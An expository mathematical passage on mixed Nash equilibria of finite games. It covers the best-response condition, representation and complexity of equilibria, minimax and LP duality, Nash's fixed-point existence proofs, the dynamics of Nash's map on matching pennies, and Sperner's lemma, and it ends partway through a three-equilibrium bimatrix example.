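# Mixed Nash equilibria of finite games: why they exist, how many there can be, and how to write them down

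## Finite games, mixed strategies and what counts as an answer

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Economists use equilibria to predict what rational players will do or to recommend what they should do. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise.

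The theorem leaves open how many equilibria a game has and how to write one down. Writing one down is not trivial, because an equilibrium is a list of probabilities, which are real numbers, and a page or a computer's memory holds only finitely many symbols. The way equilibria are represented determines which questions about them a computer can handle and how hard those questions are.

### Games in a table

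A finite game has n players, each with a finite set of choices called pure strategies. All players choose at the same time. A payoff table lists a number, the payoff, for each player at every combination of pure strategies, one per player. Payoffs measure how much the players value the outcomes, on a scale chosen so that a player choosing among gambles prefers the one with the highest average payoff.

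With two players the table is a rectangle. The row player picks one of m rows, the column player picks one of n columns, and the cell where they meet holds two payoffs. Game theorists usually separate these into two matrices, A for the row player and B for the column player, and call the result a bimatrix game. Nash's paper contains this small one:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, −3 | −4, 4 |
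| **b** | −5, 5 | 3, −4 |

The row player's payoff comes first in each cell. If the players choose a and α, the row player gets 5 and the column player loses 3.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, for example "a with probability 1/4, b with probability 3/4". Its support is the set of pure strategies that have positive probability, here both a and b. A pure strategy is the special case in which the support has one member. The most obvious way to interpret a mixed strategy is that a player rolls dice before each move. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, describes another interpretation, in which each player stands for a whole population and the probability of an action is the fraction of that population who choose it. Osborne treats the two interpretations as equivalent, and the mathematics is the same for both.

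Players randomise independently, so the chance of reaching a cell is the product of the probabilities with which the players choose its row and its column. A player's expected payoff is the average of that player's payoffs over all cells, each weighted by its chance. If x lists the row player's probabilities and y the column player's, the row player expects

Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ,

and the column player expects the same sum with bᵢⱼ in place of aᵢⱼ. With more players the weights are longer products, one factor per player.

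A best response to the other players' strategies is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of mixed strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

### The best-response condition

Checking the definition directly would take infinitely many comparisons, because a player has infinitely many mixed strategies to switch to. The best-response condition reduces these to finitely many. It states that a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy in its support is a best response. Nash gave it as a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibrium, and the proof below is from von Stengel (2021), *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*.

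Fix the column player's mixed strategy y. Let rᵢ be the row player's expected payoff from playing row i against y, and let u be the largest of the numbers r₁, …, rₘ. A mixed strategy x earns the weighted average Σ xᵢrᵢ. Since the probabilities xᵢ sum to 1,

Σ xᵢrᵢ = u − Σ xᵢ(u − rᵢ).

No term xᵢ(u − rᵢ) is negative, because xᵢ ≥ 0 and u ≥ rᵢ. So x earns at most u, and it earns exactly u only if every term is zero, which means rᵢ = u wherever xᵢ > 0. Some pure strategy earns u, so u is the best payoff available. The same proof works for any number of players if rᵢ stands for the expected payoff of pure strategy i against everybody else's mixed strategies.

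Mixing never earns a player more than the best pure strategy would. A player who mixes must be indifferent among the pure strategies in the support, so any other mixture of them would do equally well. As Jiang and Leyton-Brown point out in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, a player has either a single best response, which is pure, or infinitely many. The player has no private reason to choose one particular mixture, but equilibrium requires the probabilities that keep the opponent indifferent.

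This lets us compute equilibria by hand in small games. We guess the supports, write down the equations that make the pure strategies in each support equally good, solve them, and check the remaining inequalities. In Nash's game each player has three possible supports (the first strategy, the second, or both), so there are nine pairs of supports to try.

Four of the guesses are the cells of the table, and in each cell one player would gain by switching. At (a, α) the column player would switch to β and get 4 instead of −3. At (a, β) the row player would switch to b, at (b, β) the column player would switch to α, and at (b, α) the row player would switch to a. In four more, one player mixes and the other does not. These also fail, because each pure strategy in this game has only one best response, so the opponent has no reason to mix.

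In the remaining guess, both players mix. Let p be the probability of a and q the probability of α. The row player expects 5q − 4(1 − q) = 9q − 4 from a and −5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 8q from b. Setting these equal gives q = 7/17. The column player expects 5 − 8p from α and 8p − 4 from β, and these are equal when p = 9/16. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and neither player has a pure strategy outside the support that might do better, so this is an equilibrium, and the only one. The row player expects −5/17 and the column player 1/2. The row player's payoffs determined the column player's probabilities, and vice versa.

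The inequalities matter as much as the equations. If the row player's payoff at (b, β) is −5 instead of 3, b yields −5 whatever the column player does. The equation becomes 9q − 4 = −5, whose solution, q = −1/9, is not a probability. That guess is now wrong, and (a, β) is an equilibrium instead.

The procedure is the same in larger bimatrix games. For supports of k rows and k columns, the column player's k probabilities and the row player's payoff are k + 1 unknowns in k + 1 linear equations. One equation makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the other k set the expected payoff of each supported row equal to the row player's payoff. A second system of the same size gives the row player's probabilities. The solution is an equilibrium if no probability is negative and no pure strategy outside the supports would earn its player more.

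### Degenerate, nondegenerate and generic

Counting equations against unknowns works as long as the payoffs contain no coincidences. A bimatrix game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy of either player has more pure best responses than there are pure strategies in its support. Nash's game above is nondegenerate. Each pure strategy has one best response, and a mixture of two strategies has at most two, because the opponent has only two pure strategies.

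A two-player game is degenerate if some mixed strategy has more pure best responses than pure strategies in its support. Another of Nash's examples is an extreme case. The row player gets 1 if the column player chooses α and 0 otherwise, while the column player gets 1 if the row player chooses a and 0 otherwise. Neither player can affect their own payoff, so every pure strategy has two pure best responses, and every pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium.

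In a nondegenerate game, the two supports in an equilibrium must have equal size. By the best-response condition, the row player's support contains only best responses to the column player's strategy. Nondegeneracy limits the number of those best responses to the size of the column player's support, so the row player's support is no larger than the column player's. The same argument with the players exchanged gives the opposite inequality. When guessing supports in such a game, one can therefore skip pairs of unequal size, and each remaining pair gives at most one equilibrium.

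A property of games is generic if it holds for all payoffs outside a set of measure zero, or loosely, if payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range have it with probability 1. Having no two equal payoffs in the table is a generic property, and so is nondegeneracy. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) explains why nondegeneracy is generic in terms of dimension. A mixed strategy with k pure strategies in its support has k − 1 probabilities to adjust, since the last one follows from the others. Making k of the opponent's strategies equally good takes k − 1 equations, which uses up that freedom. One more best response would require one more equation, which could hold only by coincidence.

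Such accidents are rare among random tables but fairly common among the games people write down. McKelvey and McLennan (1996), in *Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games*, note that they arise easily when the table summarises a game with several successive moves. If two strategies differ only in what they prescribe for a position that play never reaches, their payoffs are identical. A method that works only for generic games does not cover these games.

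### What a computer needs

An algorithm takes a finite string of symbols as input and outputs another. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) describes a search problem in these terms, as a set of instances, each a finite string, with a set of acceptable answers for each instance. Here an instance is a game, and in the basic version of the problem any equilibrium of that game is acceptable. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has one.

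The input is finite only if every payoff can be written out in full. By convention, payoffs are rational numbers, each stored as a numerator and a denominator in binary. The bit length of a number is how many binary digits this takes. The fraction 9/16 becomes 1001 over 10000, which is nine bits in all, and the integer one million takes only twenty. The bit length of a game is the total for its whole description, so it depends on the number of payoffs as well as their size. A game with two players and ten strategies per player has 200 payoffs, while a game with ten players and two strategies per player has 10,240.

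Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's bit length. An algorithm that counts one by one up to a payoff does not qualify, because the number of steps can grow exponentially with the payoff's bit length. For example, it takes a million steps for a payoff of one million, which can be written in twenty bits.

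Restricting payoffs to rational numbers also rules out a trivial way of producing complicated equilibria. Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, recall a result that David Kreps published in 1981: if every player has two strategies, then any profile in which all of them play both strategies with positive probability is the only equilibrium of some game. But the construction uses those probabilities to define the payoffs, so the equilibrium has irrational probabilities only if the payoffs are irrational too. When the payoffs are rational, any complexity in an equilibrium must come from the strategic situation. The same holds for integer payoffs, since multiplying a player's payoffs by a common denominator doesn't change the equilibria.

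The output has to be finite too, and there should be a way to check it. We can check a single equilibrium written in fractions using the best-response condition. We compute the expected payoff of every pure strategy against the other players' proposed strategies, then see whether each strategy in a support reaches its player's maximum. In Nash's game this takes four short sums, which give −5/17 for both rows and 1/2 for both columns. A list that supposedly contains all equilibria is harder to verify, because the same calculation can confirm that each entry is an equilibrium but can't show whether any are missing.

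McKelvey and McLennan put whether one equilibrium or all of them are wanted first among the factors that decide which method to use. If the probabilities are irrational, even a request for one equilibrium has to be restated. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, list finite substitutes for the exact answer: the first k binary digits of the probabilities in some equilibrium, the answer to a yes-or-no question such as whether a probability is at least 1/3, or fractions within a chosen distance of some equilibrium.

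These substitutes are not interchangeable. The first k binary digits give an approximation with an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ, but an approximation very close to 1/2 may leave even the first digit undecided, because that digit changes at 1/2. Finitely many digits may also fail to settle a comparison. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101…, and a probability whose digits have matched this pattern so far may still be above, below or equal to 1/3.

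### Three difficulties of representation

Three problems can prevent the output from being finite and reasonably short. Each occurs in games with small integer payoffs.

An equilibrium may have irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions of integers. In a bimatrix game, the equations for a guessed pair of supports are linear, so if their coefficients are rational and they have a solution, they have a rational one. In a game with n players, the expected payoff of a pure strategy contains products of n − 1 opponents' probabilities, so with three or more players the equations are generally not linear. Polynomial equations with integer coefficients may have no rational solution, as with x² = 2. This affects both storing an equilibrium and playing it. A player can draw exactly from a distribution with rational probabilities using only integer arithmetic, but Orzech and Rinard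 report that the known exact methods for irrational probabilities need arithmetic of unlimited precision.

A finite list of equilibria may be exponentially long, even if every entry is a simple fraction. In a nondegenerate bimatrix game with n strategies on each side, the number of support pairs of equal size is the binomial coefficient "2n choose n" minus 1. There are 5 such pairs for n = 2, 184,755 for n = 10 and about 138 billion for n = 20, although the table grows only from 200 payoffs at n = 10 to 800 at n = 20. Most of these pairs may yield no equilibrium, and a clever algorithm could skip them. But if the equilibria themselves are that numerous, every algorithm that lists them all will take at least that many steps, because printing each one takes at least one step.

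The set of equilibria may also be infinite. It then can't be listed in full and needs a finite description instead, much as two endpoints describe a line segment. For Nash's game in which neither player influences their own payoff, "every pair of mixed strategies" describes the whole set. Other infinite sets need more elaborate descriptions, and the kind that works depends on the shapes that sets of equilibria can take.

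## Matching pennies and Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin showing heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ. The loser pays the winner 1.

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell of the table is an equilibrium. When the coins match, the column player would gain 2 by turning their coin over, and when the coins differ, the row player would gain 2 by doing the same.

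If the players may randomise, there is exactly one equilibrium. Let p be the probability that the row player shows heads and q the probability that the column player does. As in Nash's nondegenerate two-by-two game, each pure strategy has only one best response, so both players must mix and be indifferent between heads and tails. The row player expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, which are equal only at q = 1/2. The column player expects 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails, which gives p = 1/2. At this equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is 0 from either choice.

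This equilibrium is easy to write down and easy to play. Each player tosses a fair coin once per round, so n rounds take n random bits per player. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, ask whether players can manage with fewer.

### Zero-sum games and linear programming

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. More than twenty years before Nash's theorem, von Neumann (1928) proved the minimax theorem, an existence theorem for two-player games of this kind, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games").

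Suppose the row player has to announce a mixed strategy x before the column player moves. The column player will pick whichever column is worst for the row player, so the row player should choose the x whose worst case is best. The resulting payoff is the max-min value. If the column player has to announce y first, the row player gets the min-max value instead. Announcing first can't be an advantage, so the max-min value is at most the min-max value. In matching pennies with pure strategies there is a gap between them: a player who announces heads or tails loses, so the values are −1 and 1. The minimax theorem states that mixed strategies always close the gap:

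maxₓ min_y Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ = min_y maxₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ.

The common number v is the value of the game. For matching pennies it is 0.

If x attains the maximum on the left and y attains the minimum on the right, then x guarantees the row player at least v and y holds the row player to at most v. Played against each other, they give exactly v, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so (x, y) is an equilibrium. Conversely, if (x, y) is an equilibrium with payoff w to the row player, then x guarantees the row player at least w and y holds the row player to at most w, so w is the value. The minimax theorem is therefore equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium in zero-sum games.

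So each player can look for an optimal strategy without knowing the other's. The column player's problem is to

minimise v subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ ≤ v for every row i, yⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ yⱼ = 1.

This is a linear program, because the quantity being optimised and the constraints are all linear in the unknowns y and v. The row player's problem is to maximise u subject to Σᵢ xᵢ aᵢⱼ ≥ u for every column j, with x a probability distribution. The two programs are duals of each other. The duality theorem of linear programming states that if the constraints of both programs can be satisfied, then their optimal values are equal. Here they can, because any mixed strategy satisfies the constraints for a suitable u or v. Hence the optimal values of u and v are equal, which is the minimax theorem. In matching pennies the column player minimises v subject to 2q − 1 ≤ v and 1 − 2q ≤ v. Adding the two inequalities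 gives v ≥ 0, and v = 0 is possible only when q = 1/2.

In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) recounts that George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947. Von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that duality was equivalent to the minimax theorem. Dantzig published a derivation of duality from the minimax theorem in 1951, but it relied on an extra assumption about the solution of the game. Adler completed the derivation in 2013, and von Stengel gives a more direct proof. An algorithm for zero-sum games can therefore also solve any linear program or show that it has no optimal solution.

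Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic operations it performs grows with the bit length of the data. In November 2026 OpenAI settled the long-open question of whether this can be avoided by finding a strongly polynomial algorithm, as Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. For a zero-sum game, the number of operations this algorithm performs is at most polynomial in the number of rows and columns, regardless of the bit length of the payoffs.

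None of this carries over directly to a general bimatrix game, where maximising the column player's payoff is no longer the same as minimising the row player's. The best-response condition links x to y, and that link isn't linear unless the supports are already known. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria also give the same payoffs and any optimal x forms an equilibrium with any optimal y, but neither is true in general.

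### The proof from Kakutani's theorem

Nash (1949) first proved that an equilibrium exists for any number of players, in a note of about one page that appeared in print in 1950. A profile is a list of mixed strategies, one per player. In Nash's terms, a profile t counters a profile s if each player's strategy in t is a best response to the other players' strategies in s. The best-response correspondence assigns to each profile s the set B(s) of all profiles that counter s. It is called a correspondence rather than a function because B(s) may contain many profiles. An equilibrium is a profile s that counters itself, that is, s ∈ B(s).

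Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem guarantees such a self-countering point under three conditions. The set of all profiles must be nonempty, closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points). Each set B(s) must also be nonempty and convex. The correspondence must have a closed graph, meaning that if profiles s₁, s₂, … approach s, profiles t₁, t₂, … approach t, and each tₖ counters sₖ, then t counters s.

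Finite games meet all these conditions. Each player's mixed strategies form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, whose corners are the pure strategies. A simplex is closed, bounded and convex, and so is the product of all the players' simplices. B(s) is nonempty because at least one of a player's finitely many pure strategies is always a best response. It is convex because any mixture of best responses is also a best response.

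The closed graph follows from continuity. That tₖ counters sₖ means that, for every player i and every alternative strategy r,

uᵢ(tₖ's strategy for i, the others in sₖ) ≥ uᵢ(r, the others in sₖ),

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff. Expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities, so both sides change continuously, and the inequality survives in the limit. Kakutani's theorem then supplies a profile s with s ∈ B(s).

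A graph can show the argument for matching pennies, with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis. The row player's best response is p = 0 when q is below 1/2 and p = 1 when q is above 1/2. At q = 1/2, every p from 0 to 1 is a best response, so the row player's best responses form an unbroken curve with a horizontal stretch in the middle. The column player's curve runs along q = 1 for p below 1/2, drops vertically at p = 1/2, and continues along q = 0. The curves cross only at (1/2, 1/2). Without mixed strategies, only the corners of the square remain, and no corner lies on both curves.

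In a footnote, Nash thanked David Gale for suggesting the use of Kakutani's theorem to simplify the proof. Kakutani's theorem had a forerunner in a 1937 economics paper by von Neumann, which generalised Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to treat a system of economic equations. The paper is listed in Kuhn and Tucker (1958), *John von Neumann's work in the theory of games and mathematical economics*.

### The proof from Brouwer's theorem

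Nash published another proof in the 1951 paper and called it a considerable improvement. It uses only the older and simpler theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912: a continuous function f from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point, a point z with f(z) = z.

The hard part of the proof is finding a suitable function. Nash's function moves each player part of the way towards pure strategies that would do better, and the move shrinks to zero as the possible improvement does. A function that sent each player straight to a best response would not work, because best responses can change discontinuously. In matching pennies, the column player's best response switches from heads with probability 1 to tails with probability 1 as p passes 1/2.

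Let s be a profile. For each player i and pure strategy a, define the gain

gᵢₐ(s) = max(0, uᵢ(a, the others in s) − uᵢ(s)).

This is what player i would gain by switching from the current mixed strategy to a, or zero if the switch would not help. Write sᵢ(a) for the current probability of a. The new probability is

sᵢ′(a) = (sᵢ(a) + gᵢₐ(s)) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ_b(s)),

where the sum runs over all of player i's pure strategies. The numerator adds each strategy's gain to its probability. The numerators sum to 1 plus the total gain, so dividing by that amount makes the new probabilities sum to 1 again. None of them is negative. The map T that sends s to s′ therefore takes profiles to profiles. It is continuous because expected payoffs are continuous, taking the maximum with zero preserves continuity, and the denominator is never less than 1. By Brouwer's theorem T has a fixed point.

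We still need to prove that a profile is a fixed point of T if and only if it is an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to a pure strategy, so every gain is zero and the formula reduces to sᵢ′(a) = sᵢ(a). Every equilibrium is therefore a fixed point.

For the other direction, let s be a fixed point and pick any player i. The payoff uᵢ(s) is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in player i's support. They can't all exceed their own average, so some strategy a in the support earns at most uᵢ(s), and its gain is zero. Write G for player i's total gain. Because s is a fixed point,

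sᵢ(a) = sᵢ(a) / (1 + G).

Since a is in the support, sᵢ(a) is positive, and dividing by it gives 1 + G = 1, so G = 0. Gains are never negative, so all of player i's gains are zero, and no pure strategy would do better than the current mixture. By linearity, no mixed strategy would either. The same holds for every player, so s is an equilibrium.

Nash's map adds gains to probabilities, so an unused strategy with a positive gain enters the mixture at the next step. The replicator map, a standard model in biology, instead multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on how well the strategy does. A strategy with probability zero then stays at zero even if it would be the best reply, so every pure profile is a fixed point, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

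### The map at work on matching pennies

Suppose both players show heads for certain, so (p, q) = (1, 1). The row player gets 1 and can't gain by switching to tails. The column player gets −1 and would get 1 from tails, a gain of 2. The column player's probability of heads therefore becomes (1 + 0)/(1 + 2) = 1/3, while p stays at 1.

At (1, 1/3) the row player expects −1/3. Tails would yield 1/3, a gain of 2/3, so p becomes 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. The column player expects 1/3 and could get 1 from tails, also a gain of 2/3, so q becomes (1/3)/(5/3) = 1/5. The new profile is (3/5, 1/5). The next three are about (0.35, 0.19), (0.24, 0.45) and (0.23, 0.65). The profiles move clockwise around the equilibrium, and after eight steps they reach about (0.74, 0.51).

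They need not ever settle down. Starting from (3/4, 1/2), the map produces

(3/4, 1/3), (1/2, 1/4), (1/3, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2), (1/4, 2/3), (1/2, 3/4), (2/3, 3/4)

and then (3/4, 1/2) again. From there it repeats the same eight profiles forever. Hofbauer, in *Game Dynamics*, reports that Becker and colleagues found convergence to an orbit of period eight in this game.

Starting closer to the equilibrium doesn't help. Write p = 1/2 + c and q = 1/2 + d, where c and d are small. To a first approximation one step of the map replaces c by c + d and d by d − c. Since

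(c + d)² + (d − c)² = 2(c² + d²),

each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about √2 and turns the profile through 45 degrees. The equilibrium is a fixed point, but it pushes nearby profiles away.

Multiplying all gains by a factor h below 1 makes the steps smaller but leaves the fixed points unchanged, because they are still the profiles at which all gains vanish. According to results of Geller, Kitchens and Misiurewicz that Hofbauer summarises, small steps lead the profile to a closed loop around the equilibrium, and the loop's radius shrinks in proportion to h. The players get close to the equilibrium but keep circling it. Nearby paths spiral in to the equilibrium itself only in the limit of continuous time, where a differential equation replaces the map.

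In *Dynamics of the Nash Map*, Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007) sorted games with two players and two strategies each into three classes by their dynamics. Kitchens (2008) characterises these classes in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*. If a player has a dominant strategy, one that is better whatever the opponent does, the dynamics are trivial, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Matching pennies represents the class with rotating, or elliptic, dynamics. The game of chicken, in which each player wants to hold firm if the other gives way, represents the class with hyperbolic dynamics, where a fixed point attracts profiles along some directions and repels them along others.

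A cleverer rule for updating strategies can't fix the problem in every game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, considered every continuous rule under which the next profile depends only on the current one, with no memory or randomness. They found a degenerate game with three strategies per player in which any such rule has starting points that do not lead to an equilibrium. For every nondegenerate game they could construct a rule that does converge, but the construction takes exponential time unless the class PPAD is easy. They also found a set of games of positive measure, with payoffs between 0 and 1, in which no rule of this type always leads even to an approximate equilibrium where each player is within about 0.09 of their best payoff.

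Nash used the map T to prove that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of strategies, possibly with players exchanging roles, that leaves the payoffs unchanged. T respects every symmetry, so it sends symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles. These profiles form a closed convex set, so Brouwer's theorem gives T a fixed point there, which is a symmetric equilibrium. Matching pennies has a symmetry that sends (p, q) to (1 − q, p). This is a quarter turn of the square that fixes only its centre, which shows without computing any payoffs that (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium.

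### How Sperner's lemma gives Brouwer's theorem

Brouwer's theorem has a combinatorial proof based on a lemma that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. Jiang and Leyton-Brown give the full proof for any dimension. The case of a triangle illustrates the idea.

Suppose a triangle with corners 0, 1 and 2 is divided into small triangles that meet edge to edge, and every vertex of the subdivision is labelled 0, 1 or 2. Each corner of the big triangle gets its own number, and a vertex on a side of the big triangle gets the number of one of that side's two endpoints. Interior vertices may get any label. By Sperner's lemma, an odd number of the small triangles, and so at least one, carry all three labels.

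The proof treats the small triangles as rooms and calls an edge a door if its ends have labels 0 and 1. On the side from corner 0 to corner 1, the labels start at 0 and end at 1, so they change an odd number of times, and this side has an odd number of doors. The other two sides have none. A room with all three labels has exactly one door, and every other room has either two doors or none. Suppose we walk in through a door on the outer side and leave each room by its second door, if it has one. We can never return to a room we have left, because that room would need a third door, so the walk must end in a room with all three labels or go back out through the outer side. Each walk that goes back out uses two outer doors. Since the number of outer doors is odd, an odd number of walks, and therefore at least one, end in a room with all three labels. Any three-label rooms that these walks don't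 reach pair up as the two ends of walks that never reach the outer side, so the total number of three-label rooms is odd.

To get Brouwer's theorem, take a continuous function f from the triangle to itself. Describe each point v by three nonnegative coordinates that sum to 1, giving the weight of each corner. Label v with some i for which vᵢ is positive and f does not increase the i-th coordinate. Such an i always exists, because if f increased every positive coordinate, the coordinates of f(v) would sum to more than 1. This labelling obeys Sperner's rules, so some small triangle has all three labels. Repeat this with finer and finer subdivisions. Because the big triangle is closed and bounded, some subsequence of the fully labelled small triangles converges to a point z. Each of these triangles has a vertex at which f does not increase coordinate 0, another for coordinate 1 and another for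 coordinate 2. All three vertices approach z, so by continuity f increases none of z's coordinates. The coordinates of z and of f(z) both sum to 1, so none can decrease either, and f(z) = z.

The set of mixed-strategy profiles in a game is a product of simplices, which in matching pennies is a square. A square can be stretched continuously onto a triangle, and back again, by moving points along rays from an interior point. Any product of simplices can be stretched onto a single simplex of the same dimension in the same way. Since every continuous function from a simplex to itself has a fixed point, so does every continuous function from a product of simplices to itself.

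### Why the proof is no efficient method

Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but does not give a way to find it. Iterating Nash's map fails on matching pennies, and even where the iteration converges it can be very slow. This happens even in the trivial problem of a single player choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0. If the player starts by making the worse choice with probability 1, the map lowers that probability to 1/2, then 1/3, and after n steps to 1/(n + 1). Getting the error below 2⁻²⁰, or about twenty correct binary digits, takes more than a million steps, and each further digit doubles the number.

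Walking through a Sperner subdivision is more reliable, because the walk always finds a fully labelled cell. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of strategies. In a bimatrix game with twenty strategies per player, a profile has 38 free probabilities, and cutting each of these directions into ten parts gives at least 10³⁸ cells. The proof shows only that the walk visits no cell twice, so the number of cells is its only bound on the walk's length. The walk ends in a small region where Nash's map moves points very little, but this region need not be near an exact fixed point. Taking the limit over finer subdivisions gives an exact fixed point, but the proof shows only that a convergent subsequence exists, not how to choose it or how fast it converges. Computer scientists later based the complexity classes PPAD and FIXP on such searches.

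Yanovskaya's entry *Nash theorem (in game theory)* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* states that all known proofs of the general theorem rely on a fixed-point theorem. For two players, an algorithm by Lemke and Howson proves that an equilibrium exists without one, by following a path along the edges of polytopes.

### What happens without the assumptions

Each hypothesis of Brouwer's theorem is necessary. Rotating a circle by a quarter turn moves every point, which is possible because a circle is not convex. Adding 1 to every real number also leaves nothing fixed, because the line is unbounded. Halving every number in the interval from 0 to 1 fixes only 0, so if we remove 0, the interval is no longer closed and halving has no fixed point.

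In Nash's theorem, randomisation makes the set of strategy profiles convex. With only pure strategies, the profiles of matching pennies are four separate points, and the game has no equilibrium. Expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities. The proof from Kakutani's theorem uses this linearity to show that the sets of best responses are convex, and the proof from Brouwer's theorem uses it to show that some pure strategy in the support earns no more than the average. Because payoffs are also continuous, the best-response correspondence has a closed graph in the Kakutani proof, and the map T is continuous in the Brouwer proof.

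When every player has finitely many strategies, the space of mixed strategies is a closed and bounded subset of a finite-dimensional space. As an example of what can go wrong with infinite strategy sets, suppose two players each name a positive integer. The player who names the larger number receives 1 from the other, and both get 0 if the numbers are equal. This game has no pure equilibrium, because a player can always name a number above the opponent's.

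This game has no equilibrium even in mixed strategies. Whatever probability distribution the opponent uses, the chance that the opponent's number is N or more tends to zero as N grows. A player can therefore get an expected payoff as close to 1 as they like by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, both players would have to expect at least 1, which is impossible because their payoffs always sum to 0. The minimax theorem also fails for this game. A player who has to announce a mixed strategy first can guarantee no more than −1, so the two values that would be equal under von Neumann's theorem are −1 and 1.

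If the rules set a largest permitted number n, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players name n. As n grows, these equilibria have no limit, because the limit would have to put all the probability beyond every integer, and no probability distribution does that. The sequence of strategies "name 1", "name 2", "name 3" and so on therefore has no subsequence that converges to a mixed strategy. In a closed and bounded set in finite dimensions, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set.

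A game can have a mixed equilibrium even if its players have infinitely many strategies. In 1952 Irving Glicksberg proved that one exists whenever the payoffs are continuous and each player's strategy set is compact (a generalisation of "closed and bounded").

### What Nash said about the set of equilibria

Before proving existence, Nash remarked that the set of all equilibria of a finite game is closed, so a limit of equilibria is itself an equilibrium. He added that the set consists of "pieces of algebraic varieties, cut out by other algebraic varieties". An algebraic variety is the set of solutions of a system of polynomial equations.

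Both remarks follow from writing out the equilibrium conditions. A profile s is an equilibrium exactly when

uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(a, the others in s) ≥ 0

for every player i and every pure strategy a. There are finitely many of these inequalities, and each left-hand side is a polynomial in the probabilities. Weak inequalities between continuous functions survive in the limit, which is why the set is closed. At any given equilibrium some of the inequalities hold as equations, and those define a variety. The remaining inequalities, together with the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative, cut a piece out of it. In modern terms the equilibria form a semialgebraic set, a set that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities define.

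In matching pennies, let P = 2p − 1 and Q = 2q − 1. The row player's expected payoff is PQ, compared with Q from playing heads and −Q from playing tails. The row player's equilibrium conditions are therefore PQ ≥ Q and PQ ≥ −Q, and the column player's are −PQ ≥ −P and −PQ ≥ P. If Q is positive, the first condition forces P = 1, and the fourth then becomes −Q ≥ 1, which is impossible. If Q is negative, the second condition forces P = −1, and the third then becomes Q ≥ 1, which is also impossible. So Q = 0, and the column player's conditions then give P = 0. The four quadratic inequalities therefore have only one solution in the square of possible strategies, its centre, where p = q = 1/2.

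Nash also proved that in zero-sum games, and in any game in which players can freely combine strategies from different equilibria, each player's equilibrium strategies form a convex polyhedron. A finite list of corners therefore describes them completely. In general the pieces may be curved, and a piece that is a single point may have irrational coordinates, as in the three-player poker game that Nash solved at the end of the paper.

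## A small game with three equilibria, and why the number is usually odd

Matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium. The following game, from von Stengel (2011), *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic and Extensive Form*, has only one more row but three equilibria. The rows are numbered 1 to 3 and the columns 4 and 5, so that every pure strategy has its own number.

| | **4** | **5** |
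|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **2** | 2, 2 | 5, 6 |
| **3** | 0, 3 | 6, 1 |

As before, the row player's payoff comes first. The row player's mixed strategy is x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) and the column player's is y = (y₄, y₅).

### Testing the supports

The game is nondegenerate. Each pure strategy has only one best response, and a mixture of rows has at most two because there are only two columns. Against a mixture of the columns, the three rows earn 3, 2 + 3y₅ and 6y₅. Rows 1 and 2 tie at y₅ = 1/3, rows 1 and 3 at y₅ = 1/2, and rows 2 and 3 at y₅ = 2/3, so all three never tie. We therefore need to test only supports of equal size, which make up nine of the 21 possible pairs: the six cells of the table, and each pair of rows combined with both columns.

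The only pure equilibrium is row 1 with column 4. Column 4 is also the best response to row 3, but the best response to column 4 is row 1. The best response to row 2 is column 5, but the best response to column 5 is row 3.

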